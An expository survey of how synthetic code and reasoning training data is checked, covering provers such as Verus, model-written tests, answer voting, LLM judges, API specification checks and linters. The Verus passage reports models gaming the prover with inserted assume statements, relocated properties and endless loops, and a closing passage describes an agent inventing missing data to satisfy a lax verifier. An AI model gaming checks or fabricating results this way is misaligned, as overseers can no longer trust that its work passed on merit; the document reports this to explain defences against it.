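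Zhang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o*, generated F* data with several open models that were not good at F*. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the better ones, solved 48% of 2,000 synthetic F* tasks at the first attempt. The models were still usable because the prover could identify the correct programs. The researchers also paired each failed program with its error message and a corrected version to make training examples for proof repair. After training on the F* data and examples from other programming languages, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 74% of the same 2,000 tasks, compared with 50% for an untuned Qwen model of that size and 60% for GPT-4o. The test tasks came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours the trained model.

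*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a far larger effort, VeruSyn, which produces data for Verus. Verus is a prover for programs in Rust, a language used for operating systems and similar software. In the main part of the pipeline, a model trained to add proofs to programs receives only the start of its usual prompt, without a program. It continues the text by generating a program and a specification, then a proof. Another part generates variations on examples written by Verus experts, so that the data covers features the model would rarely use on its own.

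| Stage | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 8.4 million | 34.8 million |
| After removing duplicates | 5.8 million | 8.9 million |
| Accepted by the prover | 1.3 million | 6.4 million |

Between rounds, the team trained the generator on the programs the prover had accepted, and the acceptance rate then rose from 22% to 72%. Some of that rise is real improvement, but a generator trained on what it could already prove may also drift towards programs that are easy to prove. After an update to Verus, 6.9 million programs remained. About 1.2 million of them came from repairs, in which the model used the prover's error report to correct its proof. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, points out that these examples teach a model to fix proofs, not ordinary bugs.

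A prover is much harder to fool than a handful of tests, but the models found ways to do it:

- They moved the property they were supposed to prove into the list of things the prover could take for granted.
- They inserted an `assume` statement, which makes the prover accept a claim without proof.
- They added a loop that never ends. The code after such a loop never runs, so the prover treated any claim about it as proved.

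VeruSyn therefore compares the specification before and after the model's edits and rejects any program with new assumptions. A newer version of Verus dealt with the endless loops by requiring a reason why each loop must stop. Without the filters, each round of training taught the generator to cheat more.

Even a valid proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification, and here the model usually wrote the specification too. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it.

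The results also show that the number of proved programs can matter little. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the 6.9 million programs, on 4,557 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through proofs step by step, and on both. They counted a task as solved if the prover accepted any of 100 attempts.

| Training data | 150 small programs | 560 tasks from real systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% |
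| 6.9 million programs | 79% | 15% |
| 4,557 worked records | 47% | 35% |
| Both | 75% | 39% |

The prover had accepted everything in both the set of 6.9 million programs and the much smaller set of records. The larger set was clearly better for small programs, but on real systems it added five points, while the smaller set added 25. Many of the records came from real systems in the same collection as the test tasks, though the team excluded those systems from the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a much stronger model than the one that wrote the programs. Training on the programs took 48 hours on 32 H200 graphics processors, while training on the records took two hours.

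### Letting the program supply the answer

In all of these methods, a model writes an answer and a program accepts or rejects it. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the need for a model-written reference answer. A model proposes a short program and an input, the system runs the program, and the output becomes the reference answer. The same model then trains on three kinds of question: what a program returns for a given input, which input would produce a given output, and which program fits a set of inputs and outputs.

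The faulty odd-numbers function from HumanEval would work well here. It returned 1 where the task called for 12, but 1 is the right answer to a question about what the function returns. A bug can't make that answer wrong, because the question doesn't depend on what the function was meant to do.

Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids unsafe operations and gives the same output every time. These checks would have rejected the random-number task that Evol-Instruct made from "1+1=?". Its script crashes, and even with the crash fixed, it would have failed because its output changes between runs.

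Running a program takes little compute compared with sampling dozens of answers, and the recorded answer is correct because it is the program's actual output. But every question has to be about the behaviour of a short program. The method could produce a million correct answers about what functions return without including any requests to write a function or an email.

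## How far tests written by a model can be trusted

*Absolute Zero* gets its reference answers by running programs, but most code pipelines need tests, and in a fully synthetic dataset a model writes those too. A synthetic test (a unit test written by a model) can cause the pipeline to keep a wrong answer (a false accept) or discard a right one (a false reject).

### What false accepts do to the data

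Suppose that a share $p$ of the generated answers are right, and that the tests accept a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. (In the rejection sampling formula, $p$ was the chance of passing the check, which is the same thing only if the check makes no mistakes.) The share of right answers among those kept is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Compare weak tests, which accept 30% of wrong answers, with strong tests, which accept 2%. Both accept 95% of right answers.

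| Right answers before testing | After weak tests | After strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 5% | 14% | 71% |

The weak tests seem to filter answers fairly well on an easy task, but on a hard task six of every seven answers that pass them are wrong.

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $s/f$, which is about 3 for the weak tests and 48 for the strong ones. False rejects mostly reduce the amount of data kept. If the strong tests accepted only half as many right answers, 56% of the answers they kept for the hard task would still be right.

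Sampling many answers per task makes weak tests more dangerous. If the generator can't solve a task at all, the chance that at least one of ten independent wrong answers passes is 97% with the weak tests and 18% with the strong ones. Rejection sampling should drop such a task, but with weak tests it will usually keep a wrong answer.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 1,253 programming-contest problems. Three models wrote ten programs for each problem, and the contests' official tests or judging sites determined which programs were correct. The table shows the share of accepted programs that were correct when GPT-4o wrote the test inputs directly.

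| Programs written by | Easiest problems | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88% | 44% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 89% | 56% | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 94% | 83% | 47% |

The expected outputs came from human solutions, so the main weakness was the choice of inputs. Every row used the same tests, and the big differences between models come largely from how often each model wrote correct programs in the first place. The figures are worse than they would be for everyday code, because about 30% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow.

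Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests written by four models. They found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs, even for simple functions, and often did not check unusual values or error handling. About a fifth of the tests did not run successfully.

### Why a test can repeat the answer's mistake

Tests from one model are not independent, so adding more of them helps less than it would if they were. If five independent tests each had a 50% chance of missing a bug, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But in SelfCodeAlign's string-counting example, the test repeated the code's mistake, and more tests from the same model would probably have repeated it too.

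The risk is greater when the model has already seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, keeping one hard-to-detect fault per task, and had the models write tests for these programs. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a reference solution. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected 14%.

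Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour least. The other tests therefore probably missed faults because their expected values were wrong. A model shown that a function returns 3 may record 3 as the correct result.

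Hiding the code from the model removes only part of the problem, because the model can still make up behaviour and test for it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that, across four models, 16% to 18% of tests asserted made-up behaviour when the models worked from a description, and 14% to 19% did when they worked from the code.

Separate attempts by one model also share mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of wrong formal specifications for the same programming task. On HumanEval+, both specifications had the same wrong meaning in 25% of the pairs. Writing the two specifications in different languages reduced this to 22%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the same change reduced the share from 10% to 6%.

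Using a different model to write the tests should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture. Errors also overlap more among accurate models, which are the ones people would most want to use.

### How the choice of tests affects training

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, from the AI company Cohere, measured how filtering training data with different tests affects the trained model. Unless noted otherwise, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 70,000 of these examples. Each training mix also had 70,000 examples from public contest datasets and a little non-code data. This additional data probably reduced the differences between filters. The main scores are average pass@1 over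 six benchmarks and three training runs.

The team compared three ways of prompting for tests and kept only solutions that passed every test.

| Prompt | What the model sees | What it has to write | Score compared with minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The task | At least 3 tests, 2 of them with non-trivial inputs | |
| Structured | The task, a solution and the minimal tests | About 8 tests, including edge cases and error handling | +3 points |
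| Contrastive | The task and several solutions | 5 to 8 tests that make the solutions fail | +4 points |

Training with the contrastive tests raised the model's score by 7 points. The team credits the complexity of the tests, and a separate model judged the structured tests harder than the minimal ones in 92 of 100 comparisons. But the structured prompt also calls for more tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. The prompt also includes a solution. Showing the model a solution made tests worse in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, but the extra edge cases apparently outweighed that effect here.

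The contrastive prompt is flawed because it requires at least one failing test for every solution shown, and a correct solution can fail only an incorrect test.

### More tests can mean fewer hard problems

The team next varied the number of tests from one to four, keeping the generator and prompt the same. Going from one test to two raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it.

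A faulty test can reject every right solution to a problem, so each extra test increases the chance of losing the problem. If 15% of tests were faulty, 72% of problems would have no faulty tests if each had two tests, but only 52% if each had four. Hard problems are probably worse affected, since the model is more likely to get their expected values wrong. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, according to another Cohere model's difficulty ratings of the problems that survived.

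Losing hard problems seems to lower scores. In a separate experiment, the team trained on a mix of 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and on another of 20% hard and 40% easy. Training on the harder mix gave scores 6 points higher on average, although solutions in both mixes had to pass only 60% of their tests.

Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 points in JavaScript. Using a more varied set of models should reduce shared mistakes, but this experiment gives only modest support for doing so.

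### Passing most of the tests

A filter can also accept solutions that fail a few tests. The team tried requiring solutions to pass anywhere from 10% to 100% of the tests. Thresholds of 60% to 80% worked best in most programming languages, and requiring solutions to pass every test did worse.

On LBPP, a fairly difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised the score by 1 point with structured tests and by less with contrastive tests, but lowered it by half a point with minimal tests.

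An example shows why weak tests leave little room for leniency. Suppose the tests are independent and each one fails a correct answer 5% of the time. Suppose also that a wrong answer passes an easy test 80% of the time and a demanding test 50% of the time.

| Rule | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 easy tests | 81% | 41% |
| At least 3 of 4 easy tests | 99% | 82% |
| All 8 demanding tests | 66% | 0.4% |
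| At least 6 of 8 demanding tests | 99% | 14% |

Relaxing the rule lets in most of the wrong answers when the tests are easy. When the tests are demanding, it recovers nearly all the right answers and still rejects most of the wrong ones. Real tests share mistakes, so the demanding tests would do worse in practice.

The team also replaced the tests with an LLM judge, a language model that graded each solution. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each picked a solution they graded as correct from several attempts. Training on their picks worked about as well as training on solutions that passed the structured tests, and better than training on those that passed the minimal tests. However, the judges' picks overlapped with the structured tests' selections by only about a third, and the two judges agreed with each other on 49%.

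### What experts thought of the tests

Programming experts checked the tests more directly by reviewing 300 Python examples, 200 that had passed their minimal tests and 100 that had failed. They judged only 21% of the test suites to be both correct and complete. The most common problem was missing coverage.

Junior experts then wrote more tests, and senior experts corrected and extended them. The synthetic and expert tests agreed on which solutions were right barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.07. Leaving out the faulty synthetic tests raised the kappa only to 0.09. The junior and senior experts' tests agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.77.

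Of the solutions that had failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. If the kappa of 0.07 describes the same comparison, about 57% of the solutions that had passed the synthetic tests also passed the experts' tests. In that case, the synthetic tests were barely useful as a filter. But this result applies to the weakest of the three prompts. The experts also had instructions to test edge cases and error handling, so some solutions may have failed their tests for not handling inputs that the task never mentioned.

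### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

Filtering changes which problems are in the data as well as which solutions, and this also complicated SelfCodeAlign's comparison. The Cohere team avoided the difficulty by pairing each of about 41,000 problems with one solution that had passed and one that had failed. The model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher on average than the one trained on the failing solutions.

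This is good evidence that correctness matters even when the problems stay the same. But the "passing" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "failing" ones only 5%, so many of the failures may have been programs that hardly worked. Choosing perfect solutions over ones that miss a single edge case could matter much less. The comparison also leaves out problems that the generator never solved.

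*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* found that training on two or five solutions per problem produced a better model than training on one, although these solutions passed only about half their tests on average. Synthetic solutions also came within a point of human-written ones for the same problems.

### Letting solutions and tests check each other

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early remedy for unreliable tests. One model writes many solutions to a problem and, without seeing them, many tests. CodeT runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of solutions in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks an answer from the highest-scoring group.

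Suppose the task is to square a number. Two solutions do this correctly, and a third doubles the number instead. Two of the five tests also wrongly check that the output is double the input.

| Solutions | f(3) = 9 | f(0) = 0 | f(2) = 4 | f(3) = 6 | f(1) = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that square | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| One that doubles | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

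Counting only the tests passed would favour the wrong solution, but also counting how many solutions agree corrects this. This happened in a real case where the task was to check that all numbers in a list are below a threshold. One group of 30 solutions wrongly allowed numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 tests. The correct group passed only 218 tests but had 61 solutions, so it scored much higher.

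CodeT raised the HumanEval pass@1 of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 47.0% to 65.8%. On much harder contest problems, the score rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The quality of the tests matters here too, since four weaker models scored 1.8 to 11 points higher on HumanEval with tests written by code-davinci-002 than with their own.

The method assumes that solutions and tests are independent samples and that wrong solutions rarely agree by chance. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, a weaker Codex model wrote a correct solution, but the top group didn't contain one. One of these problems depends on whether "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. Four solutions that added up the whole list outranked three that correctly added only the first and last values. The researchers attributed about 80% of the 53 failures to the model not understanding the problem, which agreement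 between its own attempts can't do much to correct.

The idea is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses the method, using agreement with generated solutions to discard invalid tests.

### Generating stronger tests

In newer methods, the model writes programs that generate test inputs. A model can easily write a short program that produces a valid list of 100,000 numbers, but it would struggle to write out the list directly.

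He and colleagues have GPT-4o write some test inputs directly and add three kinds of generated input. The first kind is random inputs within the permitted range. The second ensures that each possible answer, such as "yes" and "no", comes up. The third targets likely mistakes. GPT-4o describes flawed solutions and writes programs to produce inputs that would break them or make them too slow. Another program discards invalid inputs. Human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and at least two have to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The method costs about 23 cents per problem.

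On the hardest problems, this raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 8% to 56% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The tests accepted 95% of correct programs in both cases, so by the odds formula, the full method must have cut the rate at which they accepted wrong programs to about one-fifteenth of what it had been.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, improve the tests by trying them on solutions known to be right or wrong. They show GPT-5 which right solutions failed and which wrong ones passed, and it revises its input generator up to three times. The table compares the resulting tests with earlier ones on about 11 million contest solutions. The last column applies the formula to a solution generator that is right 5% of the time.

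| Tests | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (original) | 85% | 18% | 20% |
| CodeContests+ (largest version) | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| HardTests, made with HARDTESTGEN | 68% | 11% | 25% |
| CodeContests-O | 89% | 9% | 34% |

If the rates carried over, about two-thirds of the accepted answers to a hard problem would be wrong even with the best of these tests. The new tests may also look slightly better than they are, because the solutions used to refine them appear to come from the same pool as those used to evaluate them.

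HardTests does much worse here than in its own paper, where it accepted more than 90% of correct programs on average. The two teams tested different programs, and different rules for comparing outputs could also contribute. For example, a rule that requires identical text rejects a valid answer whose items are in a different order.

Better tests helped in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 34.6% of LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning with the CodeContests-O tests, compared with 27.1% after reinforcement learning with the original CodeContests tests.

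In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added generated tests to 257 problems. The average share of wrong solutions accepted fell from 8.3% to 2.1%, but the share of supposedly right solutions accepted also fell, from nearly 100% to 90%. Some of the rejected solutions were in fact wrong. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had previously passed, along with three that had been mislabelled as right. On other problems, the new tests were too slow or broke the rules of the task. The final filter therefore removes tests that too many right solutions fail, and drops a problem if its tests reject more than a quarter of the right solutions or still accept more than 5% of the wrong ones.

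All three methods depend on solutions written by people. Contest problems often have hundreds of them, but a new task generated by Self-Instruct or Evol-Instruct has none. He et al. leave better tests for such tasks to future work.

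## Checking answers that cannot be run

Newly written mathematics problems and requests for cover letters come with no answer key and nothing to run. Other requests call for commands that a developer could run but wouldn't want to, such as one that deletes customer records. In these cases, developers compare several answers to the same question, have another model grade the answer, or check the answer's form against a written specification.

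### Agreement between answers

The simplest check is self-consistency filtering, in which a model answers each question several times and the filter keeps the question only if enough of the answers match. If the model's mistakes vary, matching answers are probably correct, because most of these questions have one right answer and many possible wrong ones.

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, use a stricter vote in a revised version of Self-Instruct. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For questions with a short final answer, the method has four steps:

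1. A model reads two seed questions from a pool of 893 hard reasoning questions.
2. It reasons step by step, writes a new question of similar difficulty, solves it and records the answer.
3. The model then answers the new question several more times without seeing that earlier work.
4. If the most common of these answers differs from the recorded one, the filter drops the question.

Yu and colleagues call this filter Answer-Consistency. A model has more information while inventing a problem than when it sees only the finished question, so the recorded answer is partly independent of the vote.

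Qwen3-4B wrote the questions and answers. The team used them to train the untuned version of the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding a solution only if it matched the recorded answer. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Training questions | Filter | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
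| None | | 0 | 36.1% |
| The seed questions | None | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning only in the answers | None | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning only in the answers | At least half the answers agree | 3,467 | 53.6% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | At least half the answers agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
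| CoT-Self-Instruct | Answer-Consistency | 10,000 | 58.7% |

The filter also helped when every training set had 893 examples, raising the score from 50.9% to 54.2%. But more than half of the gain from 53.0% to 57.2% came from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where the score rose by ten points. Scores on the other three tests rose by one to four points.

Whether the model reasoned while writing the question greatly affected how many examples passed the Answer-Consistency filter. When it wrote both the question and the answer without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 examples passed, presumably because most of the recorded answers were wrong.

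In another of their experiments, on the Self-Instruct questions, replacing each recorded answer with the majority answer barely changed the score (49.3% instead of 49.5%). Dropping the questions with little agreement raised it to 53.6%. So voting seems to have helped mostly by removing questions that were unclear, faulty or too hard, and hardly at all by finding better answers. With answers from the weaker untuned model, the self-consistency filter changed scores by between −0.7 and +2.1 points.

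### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the question is "A cyclist rides 60 km at 20 km/h and returns along the same road at 30 km/h. What is the average speed?" The ride takes three hours out and two hours back, so the answer is 120/5 = 24 km/h. A common mistake is to average the two speeds, which gives 25. Say a model makes this mistake in six attempts out of ten, gets 24 in three, and makes a different mistake in one.

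| Answer recorded with the question | Self-consistency, using the majority answer | Answer-Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (right) | Keeps the question with the answer 25 | Drops the question |
| 25 (wrong) | Keeps the question with the answer 25 | Keeps the question with the answer 25 |

Neither filter can produce a correct example here, but Answer-Consistency at least drops the question if the model answered it correctly when writing it.

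More votes make things worse. If each attempt gives 25 with probability 0.6 and 24 otherwise, the chance that the wrong answer wins a vote of $n$ attempts, with $n$ odd, is

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,n-j}$$

This is 68% for five attempts, 85% for 25 and 98% for 101.

Real models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 graduate students who had drawn 50 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On two questions where the right answer was B, the majority answer was C in every student's run.

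Part of this agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 and its mini version still tended to avoid option D. GPT-4.1 is an old model and some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, so the 48% shouldn't be assumed to apply to current generators. Still, a vote among four letters is clearly weaker evidence than a vote on an open-ended numerical answer.

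Voting across different models helps less than one might expect, because different models can make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the same 46 questions and had 15 misses in common. On ten of those 15 they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly known connection.

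### Requests without a single answer

Voting doesn't work for open-ended requests such as cover letters, because two good answers will not match. For these, Yu and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). A model writes several responses to an instruction, and a reward model scores each one. The lowest score becomes the instruction's score, presumably because an unclear request will produce at least one poor response. They generated 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and kept the one with the highest score, because a single cut-off for the whole dataset would have favoured some topics over others.

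They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs built from 5,000 instructions, and had GPT-4 models grade the results on two tests.

| Source of instructions | Average score without RIP | Average score with RIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Planning the instruction first added 6.5 points, far more than the filter added to either kind of synthetic data. For CoT-Self-Instruct, the filter lowered the scores on one of the two tests. The filter probably favours easy requests, since "Suggest a name for my cat" will rarely get a terrible response. If the reward model doesn't detect a factual error, a request that reliably produces one can still score well.

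### AlpaGasus: grading the Alpaca data

An LLM judge can grade the example directly. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each Alpaca response from 0 to 5. They kept only examples that scored at least 4.5, which cut the dataset from 52,002 to 9,229.

With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA models trained on the small filtered set did better than models trained on all of Alpaca or on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 requests. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered set won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 14 minutes on the filtered set, instead of 80 on all of Alpaca.

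Standard benchmarks showed much less.

| LLaMA 7B trained on | MMLU (general knowledge) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| 9,000 examples picked by ChatGPT | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| 9,000 random examples | 36.9% | 11.6% |

The HumanEval scores differ by about one problem. On MMLU, training on the filtered data gave a better score than training on a random selection, but a worse one than training on the unfiltered data. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's weak coding.

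It is very unlikely that 82% of Alpaca's answers were wrong. ChatGPT was prompted to rate accuracy but had no reference answers, and its scores probably also reflected how complete and well written a response was. That could explain why people preferred the resulting model even though it did worse on MMLU.

### How accurate newer judges are

Judges have improved a lot since then, but they still depend heavily on being given the correct answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured this with 755 questions about solar cells. A program computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Qwen3-14B, with various search tools, wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula to calculate the share of correct answers among those that a filter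 keeps.

| Judge | Has the correct answer? | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% |

Synthetic data usually has no answer key, so the relevant rows are those without one. Qwen3-14B was judging its own answers, and filtering by its judgments would have raised the share of correct answers only from 20% to 25%.

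This test is harsh because some questions ask for a median across hundreds of papers, which no judge could know without the data. But Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. It accepted wrong answers especially often, 47% of the time, when they came from a system that queried the database, perhaps because they looked calculated. When it could read the queries, it caught some of the bugs, such as a mean in place of a median, but still accepted 26% of the wrong answers.

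### Why a judge with the same blind spots adds little

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Of its 300 wrong answers, 200 come from misconceptions, such as the idea that Sydney is Australia's capital, and 100 are careless slips. A judge with the same misconceptions might accept 95% of the right answers, 10% of the slips and 90% of the answers based on misconceptions. It would keep 665 right answers and 190 wrong ones, so 78% of the answers it kept would be right. If a judge without the misconceptions accepted the same share of right answers but only 10% of all wrong ones, it would keep 30 wrong answers, and 96% of the answers it kept would be right.

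Even if running the first judge more carefully caught every slip, 180 wrong answers would remain, all of them teaching the same misconceptions.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine kinds of task. They measured each judge's "verifier gain", which is the share of right answers among those it accepts minus the share before judging. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model being judged.

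Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models. The kind of task also mattered. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, but checking a historical fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

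A panel of judges looks like an obvious remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of $\bar\phi = 0.391$ between two judges' errors, the nine judges were worth

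$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 votes.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where it was unanimous. A developer with plenty of data could keep only those pairs, a third of the total, and have far fewer errors, though all the judges would share the errors that remained.

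### Checking API calls against a specification

An API lets one program send requests to another. Training an agent to use a company's internal APIs requires examples of correct calls, but making thousands of test calls could alter real records. *EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty, 2026) avoids this by checking each call against the API's specification, a machine-readable list of its operations and the values they accept.

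Claude Sonnet 5 writes a user request for one operation, then picks an operation from a list and fills in the values. An ordinary program checks that the operation exists, that the call uses the right method, and that every required value is present and of the right type. Suppose a payment service takes an amount, as a whole number of cents, and a currency, and the user wants to charge a customer 40 dollars:

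| Call | Check | Does what the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount "forty", currency "usd" | Rejects | No |
| Amount 4000, no currency | Rejects | No |
| Amount 4000, currency "usd" | Accepts | Yes |
| Amount 40, currency "usd" | Accepts | No, it charges 40 cents |
| Amount −4000, currency "usd" | Accepts | No |

To test the checker, Thimmaraju and colleagues planted errors in 44 valid calls. The checker caught 43 of them and missed one value of the wrong type. The first version had caught only 57% to 80%, partly because the program that read the specifications missed many values. For GitHub's API, that program had found only 67 of the 1,721 required values. They fixed the checker in response to the same kind of test, so it may do worse on errors they didn't think to plant.

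They then trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on 45 examples and compared it with the same model trained on Self-Instruct data for the same purpose. Each score is the share of requests for which the model chose the right operation, averaged over five training runs.

| Service, not in the training data | Untuned | Self-Instruct | EnterpriseSynth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 12.5% | 23.7% | 66.2% |
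| DigitalOcean | 31.2% | 37.5% | 53.7% |
| Spotify | 12.5% | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The lead over Self-Instruct is large, but it can't be due to filtering, because all 45 generated examples passed the check. The benefit more likely comes from writing the examples directly from a real specification. With 16 test requests per service, the scores varied a lot between runs, and on DigitalOcean a single run could favour Self-Instruct.

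A correct call needs the right argument values as well as the right operation. When an independent LLM judge also considered the argument values, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 21.3%, so more than half of the calls to the right operation had errors in their arguments. Many of these errors could well have passed the checker, which tests whether a value has the right type.

### Checking code without running it

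Compilers and linters do a similar job for code. A linter is a program that reads code and reports likely errors, such as an undefined name. In *Infinite-Instruct*, Xing, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran linters for several programming languages on answers written by GPT-4o. About 10% of the answers had serious faults, including bad indentation and ordinary prose in the middle of the code, and the team dropped those examples.

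They trained models on two such datasets and on the two combined, with and without the filter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the average over seven tests by 0.2, 2.8 and 0.9 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the changes were +0.1, −0.3 and −0.6 points, so the larger model seems to have gained little or nothing. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that linters can't catch all logic errors. The function that summed the wrong odd numbers would pass, because it is valid Python.

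### What reading catches and what running catches

The following function should return the average of a list, or a default value if the list is empty. It has two faults:

```python
default = 0

def average(values):
    if not values:
        return defualt
    return sum(values) / (len(values) - 1)
```

A test on the list [2, 4] exposes the wrong formula, because the function returns 6 instead of 3. But the test never reaches the misspelt name, which would crash the program on an empty list. A linter finds the misspelling without a test on an empty list, but it doesn't detect the wrong formula.

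A static check can also be used when running the answer would be unsafe. It can confirm that a request to delete a customer's account has the required form without deleting anything, though only a real call would show whether the account exists. A judge can assess qualities that linters and tests don't cover, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful. But a judge that makes the same mistake about averages as the generator may well approve the formula above, whereas the function will return 6 for [2, 4] every time it runs.

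## Checking that a task can be done before training on it

Most of the checks described so far apply to answers, but for agents it is often worth checking the task first. Suppose a generator writes the task "Open the Q3 report on the desktop and chart the revenue column" for a computer that has no such file. An agent attempting this wastes more computation than a chatbot that writes a paragraph in reply to an impossible request, because the agent needs a running virtual machine (a simulated computer) and may click through folders and menus for dozens of steps. If it then creates a spreadsheet called Q3, fills it with made-up revenue and charts that, a lax verifier may accept the result. A student model trained on this record learns to invent whatever a task is missing.

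In reinforcement learning, an agent given an infeasible task can do everything right and still get no reward, so training pushes it away from sensible behaviour.

### Asking about the desktop before setting the goal

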